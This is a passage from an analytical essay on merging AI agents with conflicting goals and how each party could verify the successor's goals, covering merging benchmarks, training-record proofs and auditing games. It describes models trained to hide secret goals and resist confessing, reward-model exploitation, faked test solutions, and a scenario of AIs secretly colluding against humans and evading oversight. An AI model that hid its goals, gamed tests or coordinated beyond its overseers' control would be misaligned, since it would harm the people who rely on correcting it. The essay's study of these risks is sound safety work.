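In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that standard merging methods are unsuitable for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They took three agents that different groups had trained this way from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one for coding, one for using software tools and one for working with long documents. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, but 46.2% and 54.3% of the other two agents' weights. Many of the changes were unique to one agent. Averaging the three models shrinks each of these unique changes to a third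 of its size, even though it doesn't conflict with any change in the other two.

The proposed repair averages the weights that at least two agents changed and keeps or slightly amplifies changes that only one agent made. The table gives the average of four tests in each domain.

| | Coding | Tool use | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in that domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Simple linear merge | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
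| Repaired merge | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

The simple merge scored 12 points below the tool agent and 8 points below the document agent in those agents' own domains, and the repair recovered both losses. The simple merge lost nothing in coding, which fits the explanation, since only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were unique, compared with 40.8% and 47.5% for the others. Across all twelve tests, even the simple merge averaged slightly more than the best specialist, 58.3 against 57.8.

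The repair makes sense for skills but could be dangerous for goals. In the earlier trading example, A learned to sell one unit and B learned to buy two, each by changing a different weight. The repair would keep both changes in full and produce the agent that sells two units, the opposite of what B wanted. The method assumes that unique changes don't interfere with each other, and it doesn't scale the changes it preserves by the shares the agents agreed on.

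Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found in *ARM* that standard merging is unreliable for agents. Their agents had learned from recorded examples instead of rewards, so the results are evidence about long tasks but not about reinforcement learning. They merged specialists in customer service, in office work, and in web shopping and operating systems. Plain averaging raised the office score from the specialist's 37.5 to 49.8 with one starting model, but cut it from 40.0 to 4.8 with another. With the first model, averaging also reduced the customer-service score from 43.8 to 19.1, below the 32.0 that the starting model scored before any specialist training.

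Many failures began with a small error, such as a badly formatted command that the software rejected. The repair in *ARM* builds several merges, selects the one whose active neurons best match the specialists', and copies in some of a specialist's neurons wherever the merge is weak. It does not change neurons that matter for other tasks. With the first starting model, this raised the overall average from 41.8 to 44.6, but the customer service score reached only 28.5, below the starting model's score.

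In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion to Yuan and colleagues: models trained with reinforcement learning lost less performance when merged than models trained on supervised examples. They trained a set of models with each method for five tasks (maths, coding, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking), then merged the models in pairs. With plain averaging, the supervised models lost 22% of their original performance and the reinforcement-trained ones lost 17%. The gap was wider with TIES, which drops each model's smallest changes and, where the rest conflict, keeps the direction with more total weight behind it. The losses were then 19% and 7.1%.

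Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons. A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own responses, which need smaller corrections than responses written by someone else. As the model improves, its rewards vary less and the corrections shrink further. It also learns from both good and bad responses. For maths, the total weight change was 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 6.50 after supervised training. Smaller changes leave the parent models closer together, and rewarded soups also depend on this closeness.

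These findings are mostly compatible, because Ren and colleagues compared two kinds of training, while Yuan and colleagues compared ways of merging models trained in one way. A 17% loss is smaller than a 22% loss but still worth reducing. The two papers conflict over Yuan and colleagues' claim that existing merging methods suit supervised models better. Yuan and colleagues didn't merge supervised versions of their agents, and Ren and colleagues, who ran that comparison on simpler tasks, found the reverse. Even with reinforcement learning, though, plain averaging reduced the puzzle-solving models' performance by 56%.

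Neither paper compared its merges with a single model trained on all the tasks together. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) made this comparison on AppWorld, a set of simulated chores involving several apps. One agent trained on easy tasks, one on medium tasks and a third on both. On 168 test tasks, the performance of merges of the first two was statistically indistinguishable from that of the third. The repair from Yuan and colleagues did no better than TIES, with a net difference of one task. McClendon's agents used adapters, which change nearly the same weights in every model, so there were few unique changes for the repair to protect.

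The tie is weak evidence that merging is as good as joint training. Reinforcement learning had raised the success rate from 6.6% to only 12–16%, and with so few successes the test could have missed a sizeable difference. On a score that gave credit for partly finished tasks, the merged agents did worse than the unmerged ones, though McClendon warns against making too much of that. The two parents also had the same aim of finishing the chores.

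### Skills, preferences and goals

The experiments vary in which differences between the parent models the merge had to reconcile, and this matters more for A and B than the merging method.

| Study | What the parents had learned | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues | Complete or faithful summaries, image styles, fast or gentle walking | Mostly preferences about style and quality |
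| Xu and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | Preferences about conduct |
| Zhou and Rodolà | Harmful advice, reading another model's activations | Unintended traits and abilities |
| Yuan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues | Different kinds of agent work | Skills |
| Ren and colleagues | Maths, coding, instructions, puzzles, ranking | Skills |
| McClendon | Easy and medium chores | One skill at two levels |

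Skills can interfere with each other inside a network, but they don't conflict the way goals do. A model can be perfect at both writing code and using tools, so an agent merged from parents with those skills could in principle fully satisfy both. But if parent A wants the surplus stock sold today and parent B wants it kept, no agent can fully satisfy both. Results on skills therefore show whether a network still works after averaging, but they are weak evidence of whether it balances its parents' goals fairly.

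Preferences about style and conduct come closer because they involve trade-offs. But reward models scored the summaries and chat answers one response at a time, so neither parent had a plan that the other's success would ruin, or a way to prepare for a later conflict. The walking robots acted over many steps, but both were trained to move forward and differed only in how much effort to spend.

None of these studies merged two agents with opposed long-term goals. The design of *Rewarded soups* would suit such an experiment fairly well. Researchers could train two copies of a model to run the same simulated warehouse, rewarding one for growth and the other for never running out of stock. They could then average the two copies' weights in several proportions and score whole months of decisions by both rewards. The averaged models would have to score better than a coin toss between the two original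 copies' plans, and ideally as well as a third copy trained on the combined reward. Some of the simulated months should offer a compromise like option 4.

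## How each side could check what the merged agent wants

A trained network contains no formula for B to check, so B has to judge the merged agent's goals from indirect evidence before handing over its warehouse.

How sure B needs to be depends on what it could lose. In the four-option case, suppose an honest successor would take option 4, worth 0.5 to B, and a successor that secretly serves A would take option 1, worth −1. If *q* is the probability that the successor is honest and staying separate is worth *s* to B, merging makes sense only if

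0.5*q* − (1 − *q*) > *s*

If staying separate is worth 0, *q* has to be above two thirds. If it is worth 0.2, *q* has to be above 80%.

B can look for evidence in the record of the agent's training, in its behaviour and inside its network. A perfect training record wouldn't have exposed the dispute over surplus stock, because A and B had agreed on every word and example. The agent could behave well in a thousand tests and still favour A in some situation that nobody tested. Someone who examines the network may find a feature related to A without learning what it does.

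### Whether one AI could audit another

Gatlen Culp, in *AI-2027 Response*, doubts that AIs could manage such checks. Culp is responding to a story in which a powerful American AI and a weaker Chinese one design a joint successor, Consensus-1. Culp thinks the weaker AI probably has enough leverage to make a deal attractive. Culp's main doubt is whether the two AIs could carry it out.

A model's values are fused with the rest of its network. Culp's intuition is that there is a 90% chance the American AI would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. The weaker AI also couldn't tell whether the stronger one was cheating. Culp compares this to the "lemons" problem in economics, where buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them. The weaker AI would demand better terms to cover the risk, perhaps better than the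 stronger one would accept. Checking also takes time, during which human overseers might become suspicious or a more capable rival might appear.

Fused values would be a serious problem for Dai's idea of isolating the values and averaging them. They would be less of a problem for a jointly trained successor, which can learn a compromise from examples and scores without anyone extracting the values. The difference in ability is harder to overcome, because a stronger AI may know ways to hide a goal that the weaker one has never thought of.

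Dai, by contrast, expects AIs to find enforcement easier than humans do, and thinks this alone would make cooperation much easier. As an example, Dai imagines two countries that both know the stronger would win a war 90% of the time, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They would do better to roll a ten-sided die that gives the stronger country the same 90% chance. But if nobody can enforce the result, the stronger country can lose the roll and invade anyway, so the weaker one is conquered 99% of the time.

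Culp's alternative to a merger has the same weakness. Suppose a conflict would destroy both AIs half the time, leave the American AI in control 40% of the time, and leave the Chinese one in control 10% of the time. They could instead hold a lottery with a 20% chance of deleting the American AI and an 80% chance of deleting the Chinese one. Each would double its chance of ending up in control, and neither would need to understand the other's values. But someone still has to delete the loser, and Culp sees no third party powerful enough to do it.

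Dai is optimistic partly because designers can explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, some of those minds will be very good at coordinating, and competition will favour them. One commenter replied that software able to copy itself anywhere might break agreements more easily than a human with a single body.

Dai suggests a way to deter a parent from keeping its assets after the merger. The parents could program the new AI to act as A would if B fails to hand over its resources, and as B would if A fails. Neither parent would then gain by holding back. For trained networks, ordinary software could do this by running a copy of one parent's model until both transfers arrive. But this wouldn't protect B from a successor that had learned the wrong goals.

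### Checking the training record

If A runs the training, B needs evidence that A used only the agreed examples. *OVIG* (2026) notes that checks of a model's final behaviour can miss departures from the agreed training.

B could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but that would double the computation, and because chips differ, the weights would rarely match exactly even if the operator had been honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation. The operator sends the full training record to a data centre that both sides trust, which re-runs parts of the training. This can check nearly everything about the training, including the data, the network design and the settings.

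Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to check training while re-running less of it. A model fits a piece of training data unusually well just after training on it. If A saves copies of the successor's weights throughout training, B can test whether each copy shows this effect on the data that A claims to have just used. They also have the trainer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it harder to invent a second training history that ends in the same model. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute used for training, but they are almost certain to miss a change to only a few examples.

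*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that gives the trainer more of the work. Software records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random sample of updates to confirm that the declared data produced the recorded change. At the 1% sampling rate used in the tests, re-running alone would miss a trainer who tampered with 100 updates 37% of the time, and one who tampered with 500 less than 1% of the time. The fingerprints make it harder to hide a change made between recorded updates. In experiments, the method was nearly certain to detect tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

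Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. Training the largest took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version relies on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer. B may not want to rely on this if A is good at breaking software.

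Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it carried out an exact calculation without revealing the private numbers involved. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that producing such a proof takes far longer than the calculation itself, but that anyone can check it in milliseconds to seconds. A weak AI can therefore check a strong one's calculations, which partly answers Culp's worry about unequal ability.

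For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning with an adapter takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take roughly one and a half to three days on one machine. Two AIs about to hand over entire businesses could easily wait that long. Proving the full training of a large model from scratch is still impractical.

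If the parents train the successor on their weighted scores, B also needs to know that A's scores come from the scoring model A handed over. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a proof to each score. The proof shows which model produced the score and for which request, so A can't attach a genuine proof to the wrong response. Producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. Proving 100,000 scores would take at least eight weeks on one machine, but B could ask for proofs of a random sample instead.

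Such a proof would not expose A's lie about option 4. If A's scoring model gives the compromise a score of −1, the proof correctly certifies that score. Liao and colleagues do not claim that a scoring model is well trained or aligned.

Checking the training data has the same limitation. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still shift a model's values. B could therefore confirm that A used exactly the examples they agreed on and still be wrong about what the successor learned from them.

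### Recovering the recipe of an averaged model

Each side's share of the merged agent is easiest to check when the networks were merged by averaging their weights. Suppose a certain weight is 0.30 in A, 0.10 in B and 0.21 in the merged network. The merged value lies 55% of the way from B's to A's, so A's share was 55%. One weight could be misleading, but if hundreds of thousands imply the same share, other explanations are unlikely.

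Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned this into a public tool. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, compares the sampled weights with those of candidate parents, and finds the proportions that fit best. In one test, the creator of a merged model had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents. The tool estimated them at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

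Even so, the tool did not certify that model as a merge, because two of the parents had changed in nearly the same way from their common starting point and the merging method had added random noise. The tool also needs the right candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out another model's true parent and offered its grandparents instead, the tool assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than the proportions used in a merge. It can't detect distillation, because a student model's weights don't come from its teachers' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the results as statistical consistency, not proof.

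If A and B have exchanged weights, they may not need the tool, since they can repeat the averaging themselves and compare every number. But even knowing the exact proportions wouldn't tell them what the merged agent wants. Zhou and Rodolà found that an equal merge can erase nearly all of a trait that only one parent had. A parent that reversed matching signs in its weights beforehand could also spoil the result without changing the measured proportions. And the proportions measure only how much of A's network went into the merged network, while B may not know what A wanted before the merge.

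### Testing for hidden goals

B will want to test the finished agent whatever the training record shows. If A knows the tests in advance, it can train the agent to pass them, so the weights should be fixed before the tests are chosen. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the trainer commit to a set of weights before the auditor picks the tests, then prove what the committed model scored without revealing the weights. They estimate that proving the main calculations for one 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. If A and B are both allowed to hold the finished agent's weights, they can skip the proof, record a fingerprint of the weights and run the tests themselves.

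If the merged agent passes 300 random tests without a failure, B can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in situations like those tested. But a goal that affects only rare decisions could cause failures less often than that, and an agent that A had trained to deceive might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Auditing games study this harder case. One team trains a model to have a secret goal and hide it, and other teams try to discover it. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model secretly exploited known biases in the system that scored its responses. Three of the four auditing teams found this goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that their success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. B therefore has good reason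 to insist on seeing the training record, even though the record can't settle the matter alone.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests when discussing policy. Then they trained the models not to confess. The investigator, a small Claude model, questioned each one and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

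| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made matters worse. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing.

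One hidden behaviour resembles the favouritism that B would worry about. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side did. The users it wrote kept claiming to work at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions came from the groups with weaker training against confessing.

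Suppose that staying separate is worth 0 and that B must be two-thirds sure the successor is honest before merging, but is only 60% sure. If an audit that catches 58% of dishonest successors and never raises a false alarm found nothing, B's confidence would rise to 78%. An audit that catches only 22% would raise it to 66%, which is just too low. In practice B would also have to deal with false alarms, since an investigator who is allowed ten guesses usually gets most of them wrong.

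*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights that gets a model to describe behaviours it has learned, and reports better results on these 56 models than any other method it compared. However, all the hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether success on such models carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that their models are easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged more gradually.

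Audits of this kind are also poorly suited to a successor that is honest but gives one side too much weight. B may want to check whether A's share is really the agreed 55%, and an auditor looking for secret goals could easily miss a share of 60%. The test proposed for shared agents would suit this case better. For a gain of 10 units to A, an agent that gives A a 60% share would accept losses to B of up to 15 units, instead of the agreed 12.2.

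### Looking inside the network

Nobody can yet cleanly locate a parent's goals in its weights, so B can't expect to find the successor's goals there. It could still look for signs of trouble. AuditBench included five tools that read or change a model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

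They worked best as a source of ideas. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, which pointed it toward regulation and government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool, which doesn't look inside the model. Another model secretly faked solutions to programming tests by hard-coding the answers. The features clearly concerned the format of such tests, yet the investigator still failed to make the connection.

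B would have some advantages over this investigator. It would know what the successor is supposed to value, and it could compare the successor's activations with those of the model it started from. It might also be much more capable than the small model Sheshadri and colleagues used. If A is more capable than B, though, Culp's objection about unequal parties applies fully.

### Whether the compromise lasts

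The parent AIs in Dai's proposal verify the new AI once. If it is a neural network, the result stays valid as long as its weights stay the same, and a cryptographic hash would reveal any change to them. But an agent that runs a business for years will probably need further training, and each round could alter the compromise between its parents' values.

Models often forget earlier training when they learn something new. Liang and colleagues cite results in which training on specialised text raised a model's loss on its original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, though loss measures how well a model predicts text, not what it values. Kutasov and colleagues found that trained values survived later reinforcement learning, but that later training favoured the same values. The models in AuditBench also kept their hidden behaviours through a second round of training, which included fresh examples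 of those behaviours. A and B could require every later round to include examples of the compromise, although nobody has tested this on a negotiated set of values.

The successor may eventually want to build its own successor, and would then face the same verification problem with no rival involved. In *AI 2027*, the American AI Agent-4 takes about a month to design Agent-5 to serve its interests. Culp puts the chance that it could align Agent-5 well enough in that time at 7.4%, and the chance that it would believe it had done so at 21.3%. These are guesses too, but they suggest that a merged agent might honestly try to pass on the compromise and fail without noticing.

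A shared agent can drift from its prompt over a long job. But its parents can repeat their tests as the job goes on, so they don't need to be as sure of it at the start.

### AIs that people can correct

Owners and overseers can also undo a compromise, which is why Dai thought an AI open to human correction would have trouble merging with one that isn't. Suppose A's owners can shut it down or change its goals, and have trained it to preserve their power to do the same to anything it builds. Nobody has that power over B. If A's owners could also change the merged agent, they could rewrite the compromise once B handed over its assets, so B should refuse to merge. If they couldn't, A would be putting their business beyond their control, which its training is meant to prevent.

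Two correctable AIs with different owners have a milder version of the problem. Their owners could agree that any change to the successor's goals needs both sides' consent. Shutdown is more difficult. If either side can order it alone, each can use it as a threat, and if both must agree, neither can stop its own AI in an emergency without the other's consent. Either way, people would have to negotiate the terms, so the AIs couldn't complete the merger by themselves.

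Dai worried that AIs without human oversight would merge and outcompete those that humans could still correct. That would happen only if merging brought a large advantage and the AIs could verify the result, and current auditing methods provide far less assurance than Dai had in mind. The difficulty of verification may also help people. The merger in *AI 2027* was fatal to humans because the two AIs had secretly agreed on goals of their own, and an AI that preserved its owners' power to correct it would not have joined that agreement.

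### What each route lets a party check

The routes differ in how much a party can verify before the merger and how much it can still do afterwards.

| Route | What a party can verify about the agent's construction | What it still has to find out by testing | What it can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor trained on a text | The text, the examples and the training steps | How the successor reads the text in new cases | Little, unless the parents keep copies or assets |
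| Successor trained on scores | The training steps and the source of each score | Whether the scores were honest and what the successor learned from them | The same |
| Shared agent | The whole prompt, but rarely the model's original training | Whether the model favours one parent | Keep testing, amend the prompt or withdraw |
| Output combination | The formula and its shares | Whether decisions add up to a sensible plan | Compare responses with its own preferences, or withdraw |
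| Weight averaging | The exact proportions | Almost everything about the agent's goals | Little, as with a trained successor |

Combining outputs lets each parent check the merged policy unusually directly, by comparing the probability it gave each response with the merged policy's probability for that response. A weaker training penalty could still give one parent extra influence.

With a shared agent or output combination, B also has to know that the operator is running the agreed models and hasn't secretly substituted a cheaper or more favourable one. Xia and colleagues cite a method that takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Other systems prove whole responses at 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but only for models with under 300 million parameters. The company Attestable reports a much faster rate of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter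 model. For routine decisions, B could rely on chips that certify which program they are running, if it trusts the manufacturer. It could also have several operators run the same calculation and investigate any disagreement, which works if at least one operator is honest.
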